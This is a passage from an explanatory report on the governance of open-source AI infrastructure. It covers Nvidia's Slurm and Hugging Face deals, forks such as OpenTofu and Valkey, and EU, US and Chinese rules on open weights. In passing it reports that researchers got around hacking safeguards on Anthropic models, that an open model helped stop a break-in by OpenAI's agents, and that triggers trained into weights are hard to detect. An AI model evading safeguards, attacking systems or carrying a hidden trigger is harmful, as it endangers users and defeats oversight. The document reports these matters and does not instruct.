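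The least tested claim is that open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 against the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

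One successful defence doesn't settle this, and neither does Epoch AI's result with Firefox, since Firefox's developers could use the same model to find flaws earlier. A fairer test would give attackers and defenders the same open model and measure how long each takes, including the time defenders need to install a fix on every machine. Papadatos's objection is strongest for installation, because a model that writes a fix in minutes doesn't help a hospital that can't take its equipment out of service to install the fix.

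## Who decides what happens to the shared tools?

A hospital can run one copy of a model's weights for years without needing anything more from the developer, but it needs updates to vLLM and Kubernetes to fix newly discovered flaws and support any new GPUs it buys. The maintainers of these tools decide which fixes to accept and which chips to support first. Their licence lets the hospital copy the code but doesn't give it a right to vote on those decisions.

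### What a licence leaves out

Kubernetes and vLLM both use the Apache License 2.0. It allows anyone to copy, change and sell the code, but not to sell the result under the project's name. Running a project also involves several things that a code licence doesn't hand over:

- the right to merge changes into the official version
- the passwords and keys for publishing releases, which LiteLLM's attackers stole
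- the name, which is often a trademark
- the servers that test the code and deliver it to users
- the roadmap, which sets what the developers work on next
- the money that pays the maintainers

Kubernetes was open source throughout, but for years its delivery depended on one company. Until 2023, clusters normally downloaded the project's container images from k8s.gcr.io, an address that belonged to Google. The project then moved to registry.k8s.io, an address it controls, partly so that several cloud companies could share the traffic. Operators who had written the old address into their settings had to change it.

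### Foundations, companies and volunteers

Kubernetes began at Google and now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is part of the Linux Foundation. The largest corporate members each appoint someone to the CNCF's governing board. The board controls the budget and leaves technical decisions to others, though it chooses six of the eleven members of the committee that admits new projects.

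Kubernetes has its own steering committee of seven people, who serve two-year terms. Anyone who made at least 50 contributions to the project in the past year can vote for them. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and if a takeover or a change of job breaks this limit, someone has to resign. One company therefore can't outvote the rest, but two could together hold four of the seven seats.

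Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. AMD, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined Meta on the new foundation's first governing board, so rival chipmakers share control of the budget and the name. Technical posts belong to individuals, not their employers. The PyTorch Foundation took in vLLM in May 2025 and Ray in October 2025, and both projects kept their own maintainers.

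The table compares these two projects with a company-owned one and with xz Utils, the compression tools in which an attacker planted a backdoor.

| | Kubernetes | PyTorch | Slurm | xz Utils before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who merges changes? | Approvers for each part of the code | Maintainers of each module, whom the core maintainers can overrule | Staff of SchedMD, now part of Nvidia | One volunteer, and later also the attacker |
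| Who settles disputes? | Special interest groups, then the steering committee | A lead core maintainer | The company | The volunteer |
| Who votes? | Active contributors | Maintainers, on some questions | Nobody outside the company | Nobody |
| What limits one company? | Two seats out of seven | No company owns a technical seat | Users can fork the code | Users can fork the code |
| Who pays? | Many employers | Meta and other employers | Nvidia, partly from support contracts | Nobody |

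A foundation's rules can limit how many votes a company has, but not how many of a project's developers it employs. If most of the full-time developers work for one company, that company largely decides what they work on, regardless of the charter. In January 2026 the creators of vLLM announced a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors. The PyTorch Foundation keeps the vLLM name if Inferact and the other contributors fall out, but it can't tell Inferact's engineers what to do.

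Companies sometimes give up control because a shared tool is more useful to them. In March 2026, Nvidia gave the CNCF its Kubernetes driver for allocating GPUs, describing the move as a change from vendor governance to community ownership. But in December 2025, it had gained control over another shared tool, Slurm, by buying the company behind it.

### Nvidia buys the maker of Slurm

SchedMD had only about 40 employees, according to Knobloch's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD*. Slurm's code was already free to everyone, so Nvidia was paying for the people who knew it best, the name, the support contracts with hundreds of customers and the final say over changes. In its announcement, Nvidia said that more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm. It promised to keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral", and to support many kinds of hardware.

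Some users doubt that Nvidia will stay neutral. In April 2026 Deccan Herald reported that engineers and executives feared Nvidia would subtly favour itself, for instance by supporting its own new chips in Slurm before AMD's. Several other specialists said they weren't worried yet but were watching. Some hoped that Nvidia's money would pay for overdue improvements.

An article on longform.social quotes Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, as saying the purchase gives Nvidia "soft power rather than hard lock-in". According to Rawat, Slurm has already added support for Nvidia's software faster than for AMD's or Intel's. That alone doesn't show that the purchase changed anything, because Nvidia had worked with SchedMD for more than a decade and most of Slurm's AI users have Nvidia GPUs. To measure the purchase's effect, one would compare how long AMD's users waited for support before December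 2025 with how long they wait now. AMD's new chips, due later in 2026, were to be an early test.

The critics' main precedent is Nvidia's 2022 purchase of Bright Computing, whose software manages clusters. Users of other chips told Deccan Herald that they needed extra work to get the same performance because Nvidia had optimised the software for its own hardware. Nvidia rejected this and said the software supports nearly any cluster.

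The price is easier to check. Dominic Daninger, an engineer at the reseller Nor-Tech, said in CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator* that a licence used to cost hundreds of dollars per machine each year. By late 2024 Nvidia sold the software only as part of a package that cost $4,500 per GPU each year, or $36,000 for a server with eight. Comparing these prices overstates the rise, because the package includes support and much other software. In May 2025 Nvidia released a free version, without support, for machines with up to eight GPUs. By then Nor-Tech had moved most of its customers to other products.

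Bright's customers had bought closed software, though, so they could only pay or leave. Slurm's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets users keep and develop the code they have. Slurm's source files also list several copyright holders, including the University of California, so it would be difficult for Nvidia to close the existing code. Nvidia could still raise the price of support or charge for add-ons. Andy Lin, of another Nvidia reseller, told CRN that he expects no such trouble, because Nvidia already contributes a lot of open-source software.

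As of April 2026, *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) still described Slurm as vendor-agnostic. Major releases were planned every six months, each with 18 months of support. A regular schedule helps operators plan, but it doesn't guarantee that AMD's chips will get the same attention as Nvidia's.

### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes a base of about $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion in shares for staff who stay, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, which cites Nvidia's securities filing. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the total at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. That implies revenue of around $150 million a year, so Nvidia is clearly paying for more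 than the current business.

Huang promised in the announcement that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or to run models through it. He also said that they would remain free to choose their models, frameworks and clouds, and that the site would accept open models from every developer. Nvidia said in the filing that the site would keep supporting other makers' chips and that people could go on sharing models and datasets freely.

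The deal also removes a balance among Hugging Face's owners. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which all compete with Nvidia, had invested in the company's latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia will buy out their stakes.

Nvidia could favour its own chips without breaking any of these promises. It might list them first on each model's page, or test new models on AMD's chips a few weeks after its own. Nobody would need Nvidia's hardware, but it would become the easiest choice. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as what to watch for.

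Another article from SiliconANGLE argues that self-interest will restrain Nvidia, because it paid for developers' trust and would lose that trust if it made the site favor its own products. This argument is strongest for changes that everyone would notice, since a developer is unlikely to leave because the instructions for AMD's chips arrive two weeks late. The article suggests signs that outsiders can measure, such as whether the documentation still treats rival chipmakers equally and whether Hugging Face's team still sets its own policies. noze adds technical checks, such as whether the setting that points downloads to a mirror still works and whether developers can still publish instructions for any maker's chips.

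Earlier takeovers support both sides. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion and promised to keep it open to all developers. GitHub still hosts many projects that compete with Microsoft's products, and its users can deploy their programs to any cloud. But when GitHub's chief executive resigned in 2025, Microsoft moved the company into its AI division and did not appoint a successor.

IBM bought Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, for $34 billion in 2019 and promised to preserve its independence. In 2020 Red Hat announced that it would end CentOS Linux 8, a free equivalent of its paid product, in 2021 instead of 2029. Outside developers responded with two free replacements, Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux. In 2023 Red Hat stopped giving the general public the exact source code of the paid product. It isn't clear that IBM asked for either change. Users kept their rights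 under the old licences but lost updates and access to source code that they had planned around.

The US Justice Department is examining the deal. According to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in October 2026, officials have asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, how it might use Hugging Face to harm rivals, and who competes with the site. They have also examined Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, which makes software for allocating GPUs. These questions are part of, or overlap with, a broader investigation that began under President Biden, and they may not lead to any action.

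Regulators have stopped an Nvidia acquisition before. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. noze points out that the cases differ, since Nvidia's rivals used Arm's designs to build their chips, while Hugging Face distributes models to people who already have chips. In cases like this one, regulators often ask for equal access instead of blocking the sale. Such a condition would protect users better than a promise in a blog post, because an authority could enforce it.

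Huang, who made the promises, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Colette Kress is running Nvidia for now. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said his company would keep fighting for open-source AI, but gave no details about the deal or any talks with Kress, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

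### Does the right to fork protect users?

If an owner misuses a project, its users can copy the code and continue without the owner. Two recent forks show that this can work and what it requires.

Terraform is a program that sets up cloud machines from a written description. On August 10, 2023, its owner, HashiCorp, announced a new licence that forbade others to use future versions in competing products. Several companies that sold services based on Terraform copied the last open version, took it to the Linux Foundation and promised to pay for 18 full-time engineers for at least five years. Their fork, OpenTofu, had its first stable release on January 10, 2024.

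Many online services, including AI applications, use the Redis database to keep data in fast memory. The company that owns Redis dropped the database's open-source licence on March 20, 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Valkey's first stable release followed on April 16.

Valkey could move so quickly because developers outside the company Redis already did much of the work on the software. Tencent's developers had made about a quarter of the changes since version 7.0, and Redis's own staff about a fifth. Alibaba, Huawei and Amazon had each made between 5% and 7%. Redis owned the name and chose the licence, but outside developers could maintain the code from the first day.

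Forks can also put pressure on an owner. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again, though by then many users had moved to Valkey. HashiCorp did not reverse its decision when OpenTofu appeared.

Slurm's users might be able to do the same. Hamza Mian, who runs a supercomputing consultancy, said after the purchase that some large users probably had their "fingers hovering over the fork button", according to The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm snaffles SchedMD*. He was fairly confident that Nvidia wouldn't change the licence. If a fork needed 20 engineers at $250,000 a year each, it would cost $5 million a year. AMD or a group of national laboratories could afford that. Finding 20 engineers who know Slurm well would be harder, because many of the people who do now work for Nvidia.

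Gradual favouritism is also less likely than a new licence to cause a fork. When HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences, each gave all its competitors a reason to leave on the same day. If AMD's users get each new feature three months late, no single delay justifies spending $5 million on a fork, and the users may never agree on when to act. The threat of a fork probably deters Nvidia from closing Slurm or breaking it for rivals, but does little to prevent slower support for them.

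A hospital will rarely start a fork, but it can join one that larger companies pay for. It also benefits if the threat of a fork deters a project's owner from acting against users' interests. Before joining a fork, the hospital has to judge which version will still have maintainers in five years, and if it chooses wrongly, it has to move twice.

### Why a hub is harder to copy than code

The code alone was not enough for OpenTofu's developers, because Terraform relies on thousands of plug-ins, which users find through a registry on HashiCorp's servers. HashiCorp changed the registry's terms so that people could use its downloads only with Terraform. OpenTofu therefore built its own. This was manageable because the plug-ins' developers kept most of the files on GitHub, so the new registry mainly had to list where they were.

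Hugging Face stores the files itself. If its 3 million models take up 10 gigabytes each on average, a full copy needs 30 million gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storage alone would cost:

30,000,000 × $0.02 = $600,000 a month.

Most people use only a small share of these models. Storing a copy of the 10,000 most popular ones, at 100 gigabytes each, would cost about $20,000 a month, which a university consortium could afford. Sending the files to users would cost extra, but money isn't the main obstacle.

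A copied hub would lack what keeps the original up to date. Each model has its own licence, and some licences don't allow redistribution. Some developers also release a model only to users who accept their terms, and the new hub would have to make its own arrangements with those developers. Nobody can copy the user accounts. Most importantly, developers and users would have to move at about the same time, because developers upload new models where there are users, who in turn go where the new models are.

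The software that runs Hugging Face's site is also closed, unlike its programming libraries, so a rival would have to write its own or adapt another system. Alibaba's ModelScope shows that a second large hub can exist, but its users also depend on a single company.

noze suggests judging three things separately: the licence of a model, the openness of the code and the neutrality of the site that distributes them. A hospital could have a freely licensed model and an open inference engine, and still find that the site recommends only one maker's chips.

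### When nobody wants the job

A tool can also fail its users because its owner stops maintaining it. ingress-nginx is a Kubernetes add-on that receives requests from outside a cluster and passes them to the right program inside. It is built on the NGINX web server but is a separate project. A hospital might use ingress-nginx to connect doctors' browsers to vLLM.

In March 2025 Wiz disclosed several flaws in ingress-nginx. The worst let an attacker who could reach part of the add-on from inside the cluster's network take over the whole cluster, often without a password. The maintainers fixed the flaws, but for years only one or two people had developed the project, working evenings and weekends. They had asked for help and planned a replacement, which never attracted enough developers.

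In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire ingress-nginx. The maintainers would provide best-effort support until March 2026 and then stop issuing releases, even to fix security flaws. In January 2026 Kubernetes' leaders said that about half of cloud-native environments relied on it. They warned that existing installations would keep working, so operators might not notice the problem until someone broke in.

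Operators who switch to one of the usual replacements have to translate and test all their routing rules, because those programs follow a newer Kubernetes standard called Gateway API. The security company Chainguard offered to maintain a fork for security fixes, which gives operators more time but again depends on one company's willingness to pay.

ingress-nginx belonged to Kubernetes and therefore to the CNCF, with their elected committee and wealthy corporate members. None of those rules obliged anyone to work on it. Many companies used the add-on, and each could leave the maintenance to the others.

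This shortage is common. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid, and 60% had quit or considered quitting a project. Those who answer such a survey may be more frustrated than average. In the same year, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard and the University of Toronto estimated that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion to replace the open-source software they use if it didn't exist. About 5% of the developers had created 96% of that value. The total is based on every company writing its own replacement, which few would really do, but it gives an idea of how much companies depend on a small group of developers.

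The organisations behind the servers are small too. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, had 14 employees and a budget of around $5 million in 2025. That October it turned down a $1.5 million US government grant for security work because a condition of the grant banned diversity programmes. In January 2026 Anthropic gave it the same amount over two years. The foundation can now do more to protect PyPI, but one donor's decision made a large difference to the security of a service that nearly all AI developers use.

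### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers, defined as anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU under their own name or trademark. The law took effect in December 2024, but its duties start in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
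| December 11, 2027 | The remaining duties, including those of open-source stewards |

The reporting duty is therefore already in force, and it covers products that were on the market before the law applied in full. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

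From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the open-source components they include, list at least the direct dependencies, and provide free security updates. They must normally handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share the code for any fix it writes. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

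An open-source steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to open software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation and the CNCF probably qualify. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but the law exempts them from fines. Volunteers who contribute to a project they don't sell have no duties. Nvidia's position is less clear because it sells support for Slurm. If it profits from that support, the authorities could treat it as Slurm's manufacturer.

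The law would change who has to act when a project like ingress-nginx ends. After December 2027, a company that sells hospitals a ready-made AI server containing the add-on would have to fix new flaws itself, pay someone else to fix them, or replace the add-on. This gives the company a reason to pay the maintainers before they quit, although the law doesn't require it to. Some companies may find it cheaper to use fewer open components, or to choose only those that a large company supports.

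Two groups fall largely outside these rules. Merely hosting other people's software on an open site doesn't count as supplying it, so a hub such as Hugging Face isn't responsible for every program that users upload. A hospital that downloads vLLM and Kubernetes to build a system for its own staff isn't selling a product, so it has no duties as a manufacturer, but no manufacturer has to send it fixes either.

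## Can governments control open components?

European law can make a company that sells AI servers fix the open-source software inside them, but governments often want more control than that. They may want to stop others, such as a rival army or a criminal group, from using a component, or to ensure that nobody abroad can cut off their own hospitals and ministries from one. Openness makes it harder to stop others and easier to avoid being cut off, because people can keep copies that work without the owner.

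A US order in June 2026 shows how much control a government can have over a closed model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that limited the models' use for hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models worldwide. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

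For those 18 days, any hospital that relied on Fable, whether in Ohio or Germany, had to use something else. If Anthropic had published the weights beforehand, both hospitals and hackers could have kept running their copies.

### Where can a government still act?

No government can recall weights that people have already copied, but it can give orders to the people and companies around them.

| Who gets the order | What the government can demand | What it misses |
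|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Safety tests, a delay or no release | Developers abroad, and everything already published |
| Hosting sites, such as Hugging Face | Removing a file or blocking some users | Mirrors and private copies |
| Companies that run models for others | Dropping a model or a customer | People who run the model on their own machines |
| Government agencies and their suppliers | Not using a component | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |
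| Makers and owners of chips | Refusing certain buyers or renters | Chips that are smuggled, already in the buyer's hands or made elsewhere |

These orders work better for large models. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent it from a cloud company, which a government can order to stop offering it. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good laptop, so its users don't need a cloud company.

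In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, an open-source program that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. GitHub removed the code and suspended its developers' accounts. A cryptography professor then uploaded a copy for teaching, and the Treasury explained within weeks that Americans were free to copy and discuss the code. Use of the program fell sharply at first, so the sanctions did deter people who worried about breaking the law. But in November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody owned or could alter, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

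### What US export rules cover

US export rules mostly don't cover published software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes software and technology once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction, for instance from an open website. The maintainers of vLLM therefore don't need a licence to publish code that people in China will download. A model that a developer gives only to approved users, who may not share it, doesn't count as published.

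The exemption doesn't cover some encryption software, or files that a machine can use to make a gun. The encryption exception is left over from a much stricter policy. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated Phil Zimmermann after his free program PGP spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. The government dropped most of these controls in 2000.

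In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export control on model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but a clause quoted in *The open weight paradox* exempted all published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US now has no export rule specifically for model weights, open or closed.

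The Commerce Department can still send a letter to a single company, as it did to Anthropic, though its legal authority to do so is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop an American developer from publishing weights.

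### The American dispute over Kimi K3

In August 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed export controls on American open-weight models, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. A year later the debate was about Chinese models entering the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It scored near the top of industry tests and cost much less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban leading Chinese models and that some officials had already tried to.

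Officials and outside experts discussed several options:

- **The Entity List.** American companies need a licence to supply a company on this list. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi. A government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June.
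- **Sanctions.** These can forbid Americans to do business with a company at all. Semafor reported that the US was threatening them and that Beijing had vowed to retaliate.
- **Bans on particular models.** The White House preferred these to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.
- **Tests for every model.** The Just Security article proposed letting any model, Chinese or American, onto the US market only if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control.

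A ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. It could still change what large companies such as Airbnb do, because they have lawyers and a lot to lose, but it would affect criminals much less.

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter of July 24, Microsoft and its co-signatories oppose a ban because people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also ask the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power and not to treat all distillation as theft. Distillation was in dispute because US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

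Many of the companies had money at stake. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic has said publicly that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The report and Anthropic's statement could both be true, because restricting Chinese models is narrower than banning open weights.

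In a November report, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives called for a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They argue that Beijing is using cheap models to make other countries dependent on it, and that more capable models may come to have functions that ordinary security tests miss. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes their seven-month investigation, which looked at companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor uses a model built on one of Moonshot's.

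Some arguments for restriction are weaker than others. If a hospital runs Kimi on a server with no internet connection, Moonshot doesn't receive its data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), American and British government testers found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, which weakens the claim that it was an exceptional hacking tool. The worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because auditors can't reliably find a trigger that someone has trained into the weights.

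So far the US government has mainly restricted its own purchases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the White House's AI framework left out open models. By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Three departments then ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from federal procurement in autumn 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order for civilian agencies, published on October 20, also covers products that others developed using DeepSeek's models. Private companies can still use Chinese models in work unrelated to the government.

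### Control through chips

A government can control chips more easily than weights, because nobody can download a chip. US rules already limited sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to such companies.

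A rough calculation shows what 750 chips can do. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the time needed is:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about two years.

A company can therefore still rent enough chips to run or fine-tune models, but not to train a new flagship in a reasonable time. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a source in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

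The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such services. Enforcement is also difficult. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He returned as chief executive 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress is now considering stricter chip controls.

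### China wants to be independent and to keep control

Chinese officials use the phrase *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "independent and controllable", for technology that no foreign government can cut off. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for an independent and controllable system of AI chips and basic software. Open-source software helps with this because Chinese companies can keep using programs such as PyTorch and Kubernetes whatever the US government decides, although many of the maintainers work for American companies.

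CUDA is a harder problem because Nvidia owns it. Huawei's substitute is CANN, a set of compilers, libraries and other tools for its Ascend AI chips. A plug-in connects PyTorch to CANN, so many developers can keep their Python code, but someone has to write or convert the GPU kernels it calls. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source, and later set a deadline of the end of that year. Huawei promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which let others connect their tools to the compiler without seeing how it works. Chinese operators who move to Ascend replace a foreign supplier with a domestic one, but they still depend on a single company for the chip.

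Running finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips is easier than training new ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, ran into persistent faults, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

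China supports open models partly because it is short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that open releases partly make up for the shortage and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. Open releases also benefit from the lack of American legal tools against published weights. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered policy, in which developers freely release basic models, the most advanced ones go through a security review, and the most sensitive stay in China.

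Two months later Beijing proposed export controls that fit this description. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights or core technology if the model meets any of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train
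- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure

ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model that had reached the first limit and only four that had reached the second, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is vague enough to cover many more, because the draft doesn't name a ranking and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as usage.

China's draft AI export controls would ban some exports completely, including AI that is very good at hacking and models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. But installing a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export.

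China's proposed export licences and bans would not cover weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish before the rules become final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that new open-source releases could get an automatic licence. Colville asks whether this will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open models. Even if officials always granted the licence, they would learn about each release and could later start to refuse. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal in much the same way: Beijing is letting the releases continue while showing that it could stop them.

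The public consultation ended on November 15. Companies already have to register certain transfers of the listed technologies while they wait for the final rules.

### What if the new releases stop?

Suppose China stopped its companies from publishing new weights. A foreign hospital could keep running the Chinese model it already has and fine-tune it on new medical guidelines. But the hospital would no longer get corrected versions from the developer. It would also have to rely on others to adapt the model to new chips, and its copy would fall further behind new models.

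Most users would lose little at first. By Raschka's December figures, a user who switched from the best open-weight model to the best American one would lose about 84 days of progress. The loss would be larger for anyone who chose a Chinese model for its price, or because it handles Thai or Indonesian better. The loss could also grow later, because American developers would face less competition and might publish less.

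Security is a bigger concern. A hospital that uses a 2026 model to look for flaws in its software could face attackers with a closed or stolen model from 2028. The hospital's model would still work as well as it did in 2026, but that would no longer be good enough against these attackers.

Releases could also slow down without any decision by the Chinese government. VOA cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, could be delayed to early 2027 or later because of the American chip rule. Users in Germany and Japan who planned to download it would have to wait too, although the rule isn't aimed at them.

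### The EU's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, including large language models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

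Developers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation that the EU AI Act normally requires for regulators and for companies that build on a model. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture, and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with very many users. Llama doesn't qualify because Meta's licence restricts such companies.

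The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. For an open model, protection against theft matters only before release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards.

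A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek V3 was trained with about a third of the computing power set as the EU's limit, so it could qualify for the exemption. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, are over the limit. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takon a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which a hospital is very unlikely to do.

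The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This could end a closed model's use in Europe within hours, but existing copies of an open model would keep running. A developer with no office or income in Europe might also ignore the order. The Act therefore has most effect on open models before their release, when a developer that wants European customers is still deciding whether to test the model.

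### A Japanese model on Chinese weights and American chips

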